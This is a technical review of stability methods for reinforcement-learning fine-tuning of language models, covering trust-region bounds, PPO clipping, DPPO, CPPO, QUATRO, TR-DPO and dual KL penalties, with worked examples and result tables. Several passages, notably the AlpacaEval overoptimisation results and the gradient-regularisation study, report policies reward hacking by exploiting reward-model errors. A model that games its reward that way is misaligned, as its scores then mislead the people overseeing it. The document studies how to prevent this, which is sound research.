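Generating answers is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. The usual correction reweights each token by how much its own probability has changed, but does not account for changes in the probability of the tokens before it.

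Suppose an answer has two sentences and the policy adds a warning to each, independently, with probability $p$. Judges give a reward of 1 to answers with exactly one warning and 0 to all others, so the true average reward is $2p(1-p)$. The batch comes from a policy with $p=0.3$.

| New $p$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward estimated from the batch | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
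| True average reward | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

In the batch, adding a warning to one sentence usually helps, because the other sentence has no warning 70% of the time. The estimate still uses this 70% figure even when the new policy adds warnings to nearly every sentence.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on this error. The estimate has the same value and slope as the true reward at the previous policy, and the gap between them grows at most with the square of the distance. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the result to language models. For answers of up to $T$ tokens and rewards between $-\xi$ and $\xi$,

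$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\;\ge\;L(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

$J$ is the true average reward, $L$ is the estimated gain, and $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions after any prefix. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's probability.

In the example, $D=p-0.3$ and the guaranteed gain is $0.8D-4D^2$. This reaches its maximum of 0.04 at $D=0.1$, where the true gain is 0.06. The guaranteed gain is zero if the policy does not move, so a policy that maximises it can't have a lower true reward than the previous one. The true reward therefore never falls when this step is repeated.

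Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty in their version of the bound would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the estimated gain subject to a hard limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over the situations in the batch. The proof does not cover this averaged limit.

The bound is even weaker for long answers. With 1,000 tokens and $\xi=1$, the error term exceeds 2 once $D$ passes 0.001, and 2 is the most that the average reward can change. Recent methods allow changes of 0.15 or more at a single token, so the theory gives a reason to limit updates but not a way to choose the limit. The guarantee also covers only the reward used in training, which in preference fine-tuning is the proxy reward.

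### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO requires information about the curvature of the objective, which is expensive to compute for large networks. PPO, introduced in 2017, uses ordinary gradients and maximises, for each sampled token,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the previous policy. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was than expected, which in GRPO means better than the group's average. The clip function leaves $\rho_t$ unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest endpoint. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

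| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises its probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers its probability |

A token's gradient becomes zero only when its probability ratio has already moved beyond the clipping range in the direction the advantage favours. If the ratio has moved beyond the range in the opposite direction, the full gradient remains and pushes it back.

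Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can move, even within one batch. If the current and old policies are identical at the first gradient step, every probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on that step, however large it is. In later steps, updates for other tokens change the same network weights and can push a clipped token's ratio further out of range. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) likewise note in *OR ELSE* that clipping does not bound the optimiser's step, the KL divergence or the cumulative drift.

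### How small steps add up

The trainer measures each batch's step from the policy produced by the previous batch. Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.001 and each batch can raise its probability by up to 20%, the most that clipping allows. After 38 batches, its probability can reach 0.9. If all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the reverse KL from the starting distribution is 5.9 nats. Over $n$ batches, a token's log-probability can rise by up to $n\log 1.2$, or about $0.18n$ nats, until its probability reaches 1.

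A penalty on each step has the same limitation. With weight $\lambda$ on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$, each exact update multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. After $n$ updates the factor is $e^{n\Delta r/\lambda}$, the same as for a single reference penalty with $\beta=\lambda/n$. A weight of 10 on each step is therefore equivalent to $\beta=0.1$ after 100 updates and to $\beta=0.01$ after 1,000.

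### When the ratio misrepresents the change

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a single update changes the policy. The next table uses a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 and treats all other tokens as a single alternative.

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | KL, previous policy first (nats) | Does clipping stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | yes |
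| 0.90 to 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.089 | no |

The permitted change moves 170 times as much probability as the rare token's change, and its KL divergence is about 290 times as large. Clipping removes the rare token's gradient once its probability passes 0.0012. A token that starts above 0.833 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, so clipping doesn't limit how much its probability can increase.

Qi and colleagues found this pattern in training on mathematics. Most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15, and they included digits and words such as "Wait" and "Since" that often introduce a new step in the reasoning. Removing the clip range for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made Qwen3-1.7B-Base learn faster, and removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the lower limit gave quick early gains, but performance later fell as the policy's choices became less random.

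### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which keeps PPO's one-sided rule but replaces the ratio test with a measure of distance between next-token distributions. DPPO drops a token's gradient if the distance exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the update would move the token's probability further in the same direction. Computing the distance over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative. The total variation distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

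With $\delta=0.15$, this test stops the fall from 0.90 to 0.73 but allows the rise from 0.001 to 0.002. With $\delta=0.2$, the value used in most of the larger experiments, it allows both. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, also stops the fall.

The KL version limits the loss of less common tokens more tightly than the total variation version does. A token's probability can fall from 0.1 almost to zero without changing by more than 0.1, so the total variation test never blocks the fall. The KL test blocks it once the probability reaches about 0.03. The two versions performed similarly in mathematics, but those scores measured average accuracy, not the variety of answers.

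Qi and colleagues tested whether a step limit is necessary at the very low learning rates common in this field. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. Both methods without a step limit eventually collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%.

The collapse came with a growing mismatch between the program that generated answers and the one that computed gradients. Trainers commonly use separate programs for these tasks, and small numerical differences between them give the same weights slightly different token probabilities. Many systems recompute the old probabilities in the training program and measure the size of each update from those. Qi and colleagues found that making only this change to a stable DPPO run also led to collapse. The limit had to use the probabilities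 from the program that generated the answers, which also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate at about 25% of training cost.

A much weaker rule stabilised the run. It blocked an update only if the answer had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. The blocked updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 failed, as did a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed probabilities. This is good evidence that, at least in this small test, a few large reductions in the probability of common tokens caused the collapse.

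### A smooth penalty in place of a cutoff

DPPO stops a token at the boundary but does not push it back once it has crossed. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the cutoff with a penalty. Writing $p_t$ and $p_t^{\mathrm{old}}$ for the token's current and previous probabilities, they maximise

$$\rho_t A_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,p_t^{\mathrm{old}}(\rho_t-1)^2.$$

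Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_t=p_t^{\mathrm{old}}+\delta$ for a positive advantage and $p_t=p_t^{\mathrm{old}}-\delta$ for a negative one. With $\delta=0.2$, a token with positive advantage whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 receives half its usual gradient. At 0.7 the gradient is zero, and at 0.8 it has half its usual size and the opposite sign.

The factor $|A_t|$ keeps this boundary the same for every token. Without it, the best change would be $A_t\delta$, so a token with twice the advantage could move twice as far. Yao and colleagues tested removing the factor in two settings, and training became less stable in both. They also found that ordinary KL penalties on the step did worse, which they attribute to gradients that still depend on the ratio.

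The experiments used mathematics problems in six settings, two of which had low-precision arithmetic that increases the mismatch between programs. The proposed method matched or beat the best alternative in each setting. Without any step limit, accuracy eventually fell in three settings, most clearly with Qwen3-4B-Base, where it dropped from 25% to 17%. It did not fall in the other three, so collapse is not inevitable in runs of this length. Runs without a limit sometimes did better than runs with clipping, which shows that the wrong limit can be worse than none.

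Yao and colleagues' explanation for the method's success, that it pushes tokens back towards the boundary, is less secure because the reported value of $\delta$ is 12.5. A probability can't change by more than 1, so at that value the penalty would only scale gradients by between 0.92 and 1.08. It would never reverse them, so it couldn't push tokens back. The number may instead be the coefficient $1/(2\delta)$, which would put the boundary at 0.04.

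### Budgets for prefixes and prompts

A uniform token-level limit is the same at every position, even though a change early in an answer affects everything written after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error bound weights a change at position $t$ in proportion to the number of tokens that remain, $T-t$. In a 1,000-token answer, the first token has about ten times the weight of the 900th.

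Their method, CPPO, adds two rules to DPPO. The limit on each token loosens steadily through the answer, from 0.15 at the start to about 0.19 at the end in the smaller models. This is much milder than the bound would suggest. The other rule is a budget for the whole prefix. Leaving out the position weights, the allowance for the next token is

$$\min\big\{\delta,\;\delta+\delta_b(t-1)-S_{t-1}\big\},$$

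where $S_{t-1}$ is the total change over the preceding tokens and $\delta_b$ is the average change allowed per token. Suppose $\delta=0.15$, $\delta_b=0.015$ and each of the first ten tokens has moved by 0.03. The allowance is then $0.15+0.15-0.30=0$, so CPPO blocks any update that would move the next token further away. DPPO would still allow it a change of 0.15.

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on mathematics. The scores are average accuracy, in percent, on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions.

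| Model | GRPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.91 | 28.19 | 31.88 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.89 | 10.90 | 12.78 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.96 | 28.89 | 31.11 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.19 | 49.23 | 54.79 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same distance measure and the same basic threshold, so comparing them is a fair test of how to distribute the allowance. Assigning the position limits in random order gave worse results on the 1.7B model, which supports the argument about early tokens. However, the scores come from each method's best checkpoint on these same competitions, which probably inflates them all. For the three base models, the prefix budget also rose, within a factor of two, when an answer's own token changes were large, which relaxed the limit on some of the answers that had drifted most.

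QUATRO, from Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, sets a budget for each prompt instead. It requires $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\le\delta$ separately for every prompt. The best policy is the familiar reweighting, but it starts from the previous policy and uses a multiplier $\lambda$ specific to the prompt:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda>0}\;\lambda\Big(\delta+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]\Big).$$

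The trainer estimates $\lambda$ from a few sampled answers (eight in the experiments). With $\delta=0.01$ and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, $\lambda$ is 3.5 and the target share of correct answers is 57% if half the answers to a prompt are correct. If one in eight is correct, $\lambda$ is 2.6 and the target is 17%. Rescaling the rewards leaves both targets unchanged, as with any hard budget.

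The loss includes the log-ratio between the current and previous policies. This term reverses an answer's gradient once the answer's probability passes its target. When Lee and colleagues removed the term in a test with large steps, the reward collapsed. Even with the term, the loss doesn't guarantee that an update stays within the budget, because a few gradient steps on a shared network may not reach the best policy for each prompt.

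Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared QUATRO with GSPO, which clips a length-adjusted probability ratio for the whole answer. Entropy measures how random the model's token choices are.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 32.15 | 60.85 | 0.05 |
| QUATRO, $\delta=0.1$ | 32.63 | 63.65 | 0.14 |
| QUATRO, $\delta=0.01$ | 31.02 | 65.79 | 0.20 |
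| QUATRO, $\delta=0.001$ | 29.73 | 68.68 | 0.23 |

A tighter budget preserved more variety but somewhat reduced accuracy on a single attempt. This may be partly because smaller steps leave the policy closer to its starting point. If so, stopping a run with a looser budget early might have much the same effect.

### Training with learned preference rewards

The results so far come from tasks with checkable answers, almost all in mathematics, though Lee and colleagues also report gains in programming. The case for using a step limit to prevent collapse should carry over to preference training, because numerical mismatch and stale batches do not depend on where the reward comes from. Gains in reward are harder to transfer, since a higher score from a checker means more correct answers, while a higher score from a reward model may only mean that the policy has learned to exploit that model's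 errors.

Rane and colleagues tested a different step limit directly on preference data. Their method, PPO-OR, replaces clipping with the loss

$$\big[\max\big(0,\;\alpha-\mathrm{sign}(A_t)\log\rho_t\big)\big]^2.$$

For $\alpha=0.2$, the gradient shrinks smoothly to zero as the ratio approaches 1.22 for a favoured token or 0.82 for an unfavoured one. The limit still applies to the ratio, so it treats rare and common tokens as unevenly as PPO does. It also uses only the sign of the advantage.

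Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained three times with each method, using the Anthropic-HH dialogue data and a learned reward model. Every run kept a reference penalty. The table gives the mean final reward-model score ± the standard deviation across runs.

| How the trainer estimates advantages | Clipping | Squared margin |
|---|---|---|
| A learned value model (PPO) | 0.195 ± 0.110 | 0.500 ± 0.158 |
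| Two answers per prompt (GRPO) | 0.488 ± 0.080 | 0.457 ± 0.027 |

The new loss helped in one setting but made little difference with GRPO. With two answers per prompt, GRPO's normalised advantages nearly always have the same size, so using only their sign changes little. The GRPO runs also moved much further from the policy that generated each batch, and the new loss did not consistently reduce this. Because the experiments used three runs of a small model and scored answers with the same reward model that guided training, the results are weak evidence of answer quality.

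DPPO has stronger support in preference training. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and DPPO reached higher rewards than GRPO on both models. The Qwen model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 59.4% before training. After 150 steps, it was 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO.

The later part of the Qwen run shows overoptimisation. DPPO's proxy reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but AlpacaEval scores fell at later checkpoints. Qi and colleagues attribute this fall to reward hacking and therefore report the checkpoint from step 150. They compare the methods after equal numbers of steps rather than at equal KL from the reference model, so it remains unclear whether DPPO improves the reward-KL frontier or only moves the policy along it faster.

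## Reference models that change during training

Some methods fall between a reference penalty and a step limit. They replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time, or penalise distance from both the initial and the previous policy. Repeated replacement weakens the restraint by an amount that is easy to derive algebraically, so the main question is whether these methods do anything that a smaller $\beta$ would not.

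### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference model during DPO, IPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), and put "TR" for "trust region" in front of each name. Their hard update copies the policy into the reference model every $\tau$ training steps. Their soft update mixes a share $\alpha$ of the policy's weights into the reference model's weights at each step:

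$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce one that performs poorly, but averaging works here because the policy and reference model started from the same weights and remain similar enough. With $\alpha=0$, the reference model stays fixed. Updating the reference model made training 3% to 7% slower.

The argument for moving the reference starts from the curvature of the DPO loss, which is

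$$\beta^2\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top}-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla^2 m$$

for a pair with margin $m$. Both terms shrink as the margin grows. At $\beta=0.05$, a margin of 60 nats reduces $\sigma(-\beta m)$ from 0.5 to 0.047. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that if the probabilities of both answers start to fall together, the flattened loss makes it hard to reverse the fall, and probability leaks to answers outside the data. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

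This explanation, which the paper presents as a hypothesis, seems incomplete. The factor that shrinks the curvature also appears in DPO's gradient, so resetting the reference model makes the gradient larger, but the gradient still acts only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. It does not favour raising the chosen answer's probability over lowering the rejected one's. The argument is even weaker for IPO, where part of the curvature does not shrink at all, although IPO gained the most from the method in the paper's largest experiment.

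The first test of the idea used a tiny recurrent network that chooses among three actions at each step. The network was trained on three sequences of actions, then on one preference pair made from two of them, and the experiment was repeated with 100 random seeds. Under DPO and IPO, some probability moved to sequences outside the pair. With a soft update of the reference model at $\alpha=0.6$ or a hard update every 8 steps, the chosen sequence gained probability and the outside sequences lost it. Ordinary KTO did not move probability outside the pair, so this test provides no evidence for or against TR-KTO.

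### Results with Pythia and Llama 3

The next experiments used Pythia models trained on the Anthropic-HH dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, with $\beta=0.05$. GPT-4 compared answers from TR-DPO and DPO on 500 test prompts. The table shows TR-DPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Dialogue, $\alpha=0.6$ | Dialogue, $\tau=512$ | Summaries, $\alpha=0.6$ | Summaries, $\tau=512$ |
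|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| Pythia 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

TR-DPO leads in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the standard error of each figure is about four points. The paper also reports a second result for the 2.8B model on dialogue with $\tau=512$, a lead of 7.6 points instead of 3.0, which gives some idea of the noise.

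The 8.4-point lead on summaries, the best known of these figures, deserves particular caution. The summary data contain 73,396 pairs, so one pass at the listed batch size of 128 takes about 573 steps. If the reference updates every 512 steps, it updates only once, with 61 steps left and the learning rate down to about an eighth of its peak. The two methods would be identical for the first 89% of training.

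More frequent updates worsened results in these experiments. With the 2.8B model and $\tau=64$, TR-DPO won 29.6% of the dialogue comparisons and lost 51.0%. On summaries, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR-DPO with $\alpha=0.8$ won 19.0% and lost 75.4%.

The results with Llama 3 are stronger. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B base model on UltraChat conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

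| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update, $\alpha=0.8$ | Hard update, $\tau=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

The TR-DPO paper took its results for fixed references from an earlier paper and copied that paper's set-up. It seems to have copied the set-up accurately, since TR-DPO with a slow soft update ($\alpha=0.1$) scored 17.2, close to the 18.2 for DPO. The values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ in the table are the best for DPO and IPO among several tried on AlpacaEval itself, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark of hard user requests, DPO rose from 15.9 to 21.3 with the soft update and to 20.2 with the hard one. Starting from Llama-3-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, DPO rose from 40.3 to 43.5 (soft) and 42.8 (hard) on AlpacaEval and hardly changed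 on Arena-Hard.

The best $\tau$ varied widely, from 32 for Llama with DPO to 256 for Llama with KTO and 512 for Pythia. Training became unstable with $\alpha=0.9$ or $\tau$ below 16.

The values of $\alpha$ are hard to interpret. If the policy's weights move steadily, a soft update at every step leaves the reference $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps behind, which is nine steps for $\alpha=0.1$ and less than one for $\alpha=0.6$. A hard update with $\tau=16$ leaves the reference about eight steps behind on average, so it should behave much like $\alpha=0.1$, but these two settings scored 26.4 and 17.2 on Llama. The soft update may have run less often than the paper describes, so a developer reusing $\alpha=0.6$ should first check how far the reference trails the policy.

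### What a reset does to the penalty

Suppose training reaches the best policy under the reference penalty, then copies this policy into the reference model and starts again with the same $\beta$ and the same reward. The first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. The second multiplies this by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

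which is the best policy under a single penalty for distance from $\pi_0$ with weight $\beta/k$. The penalties on repeated steps in the previous section compound in the same way.

In the earlier example with three answers, one round with $\beta=5$ moves the policy only 0.010 nats from the initial model. Five rounds give the same policy as one round with $\beta=1$, at 0.335 nats, and 25 rounds give the same policy as one round with $\beta=0.2$, at 2.22 nats. A developer who measures KL only from the latest reference can easily miss this drift. If rewards are normally distributed, each round moves the policy the same distance from its own reference, but the KL from the initial model grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds of 0.5 nats each therefore move the policy 50 nats from the initial model.

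DPO with resets also overstates the preferences in its data. If 80% of judges prefer one answer, each round multiplies that answer's odds against the other by $4^{1/\beta}$. Three rounds produce the same margin as one round in which 98.5% of judges preferred that answer (64 to 1). IPO's target margin of $1/(2\beta)$ grows to $k/(2\beta)$ after $k$ rounds, so the target no longer caps the total movement. When labels are unanimous, DPO has no finite optimum in any round, and the $\beta/k$ rule is only a rough guide.

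The rule nevertheless fits one of the Pythia results well. To make TR-DPO and DPO end at the same KL from the initial model on dialogue with the 2.8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues had to use $\beta=0.03$ for TR-DPO and $\beta=0.01$ for DPO. One pass through the dialogue data takes about 1,256 steps, so $\tau=512$ gives two resets and three rounds, and dividing TR-DPO's $\beta$ by the number of rounds gives $0.03/3=0.01$. The exact match is partly luck, since the rounds are unlikely to have reached their optima. The rule also fits the failure at $\tau=64$, where 20 rounds would reduce a $\beta$ of 0.05 to 0.0025.

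### Why quality at the same KL can still differ

If every round reached its optimum, resetting the reference model would give the same policy as using a smaller $\beta$. Any advantage of resetting must therefore come from the optimization path.

The route a policy takes to a given KL matters a great deal for DPO, because the loss does not determine the probabilities of answers outside the preference data. Policies at the same KL can therefore differ in how much probability they give to poor answers outside the data. In the comparison at equal KL, TR-DPO kept both chosen and rejected answers more probable than DPO did, which suggests that less probability had moved to other answers. TR-DPO also gave better answers, even though it had lowered the probability of rejected answers less.

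Between resets, a larger $\beta$ also concentrates training more on pairs that the policy has not yet learned. The gradient weight is 0.5 for a pair with no margin, whatever the value of $\beta$. For a pair with a margin of 50 nats, it is 0.38 at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.18 at $\beta=0.03$. No experiment has isolated this effect.

Gorbatovski and colleagues varied $\beta$ to compare answer quality across a range of KL values. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Fixed and moving references did equally well at small KL. At larger KL, quality peaked higher with a moving reference and began to fall later than with a fixed one. TR-DPO's answers were usually shorter than DPO's at the same KL. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.01$, however, the TR-DPO model repeated words, so $\beta$ must still be large enough even when the reference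 is updated.

This is fair evidence of a better frontier for one 2.8B model on one dataset. The Llama experiments compare benchmark scores without matching KL, so they don't establish whether the same holds for Llama. With $\tau=32$, one pass through UltraFeedback contains 14 resets, so some of the gain may come from a weaker restraint.

After a reset, nothing pulls the policy back toward its earlier behavior, even if it has lost skills. The Llama models showed no general decline from this. On MixEval, a mixture of question sets, models trained from the base version averaged 71.2 with DPO and 71.1 and 71.3 with the two updates. For the Instruct version, the score on competition mathematics was 65.2 with DPO but 51.6 with the hard update, while the score on school mathematics rose from 80.0 to 82.5. Single results mean little, because some of these question sets are so small that scores move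 in steps of 25 points.

### Resets compared with a falling penalty weight

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues directly tested whether resets are only a way of lowering $\beta$. They derived the same $\beta/k$ rule and trained models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8B reward model served as the gold reward, and the table shows the percentage of cases in which it scored the trained policy's summary higher than the dataset's.

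| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets clearly helped GRPO on three of the four models. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also trained with a range of fixed KL weights, and none matched the gold reward that resets reached. Resetting the reference in reinforcement learning came from work on reasoning, where the aim was to stop the KL penalty from outweighing the reward. Resets seem to have a further benefit, because Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering $\beta$ each time the reward levelled off, and this did worse than resetting.

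For GRPO on this task, a moving reference has an effect that using a smaller $\beta$ or decreasing it during training does not. The same table weakens the case for TR-DPO, which did slightly worse than DPO on both Pythia models and slightly better on both Qwen models.

The proposed explanation is that resets help the policy reach regions where the reward changes less sharply and the reward model is more reliable. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model often sits on a narrow peak, where a small change to its weights greatly lowers the reward. In each round with Pythia 1B, the size of the gradient jumped after the reset and fell again once the reward had levelled off. As it fell, the reward became less sensitive to random changes in the weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. The next round started from this more reliable region. Reaching it requires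 training well after the reward stops rising, so training with resets takes many more gradient steps than ordinary training. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that TR-DPO gained so little because DPO has no separate reward model whose peaks it could avoid.

These measurements show that the quantities change together, but not that a flatter reward causes the better results. More support for this explanation comes from a method that directly penalises the squared size of the gradient and has no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested it on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano to supply the preferences and judge the answers. The win rates of the three Qwen2.5 models are in percent.

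| Restraint | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty did best at every size. Resetting the reference model did no better overall than keeping it fixed here, so the large advantage of resets on summaries may not carry over to broader tasks. The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and the penalty offers no protection where the reward model is wrong over a wide, flat region.

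### Penalties for distance from two models

A trainer can also keep the initial model $\pi_0$ in the penalty while adding the previous policy $\pi_t$. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\beta\Big(w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big),$$

where the advantage $A$ is the reward minus the average reward for the prompt. They write the mixing weight $w$ as $\alpha$, but it has the opposite sense to TR-DPO's $\alpha$, since a larger $w$ holds the policy closer to the initial model.

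The two penalties amount to one. Inside the average, the log-ratios combine as

$$w\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+(1-w)\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0^{\,w}\,\pi_t^{\,1-w}}.$$

Dividing the denominator by its sum turns it into a probability distribution, the geometric mixture of the two models, and changes the objective only by a constant. The best policy is then the usual reweighting of this mixture:

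$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(y)^{w}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-w}\,e^{A(y)/\beta}.$$

A geometric mixture gives the initial model more influence over answers that model rarely produces than an ordinary average would. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the initial model gives one of them a probability of one in a million, while the previous policy gives it 50%. With a weight of $w=0.1$ on the initial model, an ordinary average gives that answer 45% and the geometric mixture gives it 20%.

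Repeating the update shows where it leads. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is the best one under a single penalty for distance from $\pi_0$ with weight

$$\beta_k=\frac{w\beta}{1-(1-w)^k}.$$

The next table compares this weight with those for a fixed reference and for full resets, starting from $\beta=0.05$.

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Both penalties, $w=0.1$ | Full resets |
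|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0077 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

With penalties for distance from both the initial model and the previous policy, the total restraint falls to $w\beta$ and stays there, whereas under full resets it keeps falling. This seems to be the main theoretical advantage of keeping the initial model in the penalty. The limit makes sense because once the policy stops changing, its distance from the previous policy is zero and only the penalty for distance from the initial model remains.

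He and colleagues give a different reason for their method. They argue that standard PPO confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the initial model and one around the previous policy, and that this overlap shrinks as training moves the two apart. But the region defined by PPO's clipping moves with the policy, so clipping slows the policy's drift without limiting how far it can eventually go. The long-run limit comes from the reference penalty, whose weight the second penalty effectively reduces.

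They tested the objective on the Anthropic-HH helpfulness data by adding the second penalty to PPO, with and without clipping. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to judge answers to 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | Average reward | Win rate over initial model | Win rate over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | |
| Dual-PPO | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual-PPO with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

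Both dual versions beat PPO, so the penalty on distance from the previous policy worked at least as well as clipping in this test.

Their full method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), replaces the reinforcement learning update with weighted supervised fine-tuning. It samples answers from the previous policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{w}e^{A(y)/\beta}.$$

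The first factor reduces the weight of answers that have become more likely since the start of training, and the second favours answers with high rewards. To keep training stable, DAR rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and caps the combined weight at 20. At $\beta=0.05$, an answer that is as likely as it was under the initial model reaches the cap with an advantage of only 0.15, and has a weight of 0.05 if its advantage is −0.15. So DAR mostly imitates the better answers in each batch, with nearly equal weight. This probably explains why changing $\beta$ made little difference in its experiments.

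Averaged over three tasks with Qwen2-7B, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the initial model and GRPO won 85.2%. Most of the lead came from summaries, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. The two methods were level on harmlessness. When He and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B with a different source of rewards and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR again led, with 82.6% against 76.7% for the best alternative.

These gains depend on the supervised form of the loss as well as the two penalties. A version with the same objective but an ordinary reinforcement learning update became unstable, and its reward collapsed. DAR's better reward-KL frontier is also not based on a like-for-like comparison, because He et al. measure DAR's KL from the geometric mixture, which follows the policy. A given KL value therefore allows a larger distance from the initial model.

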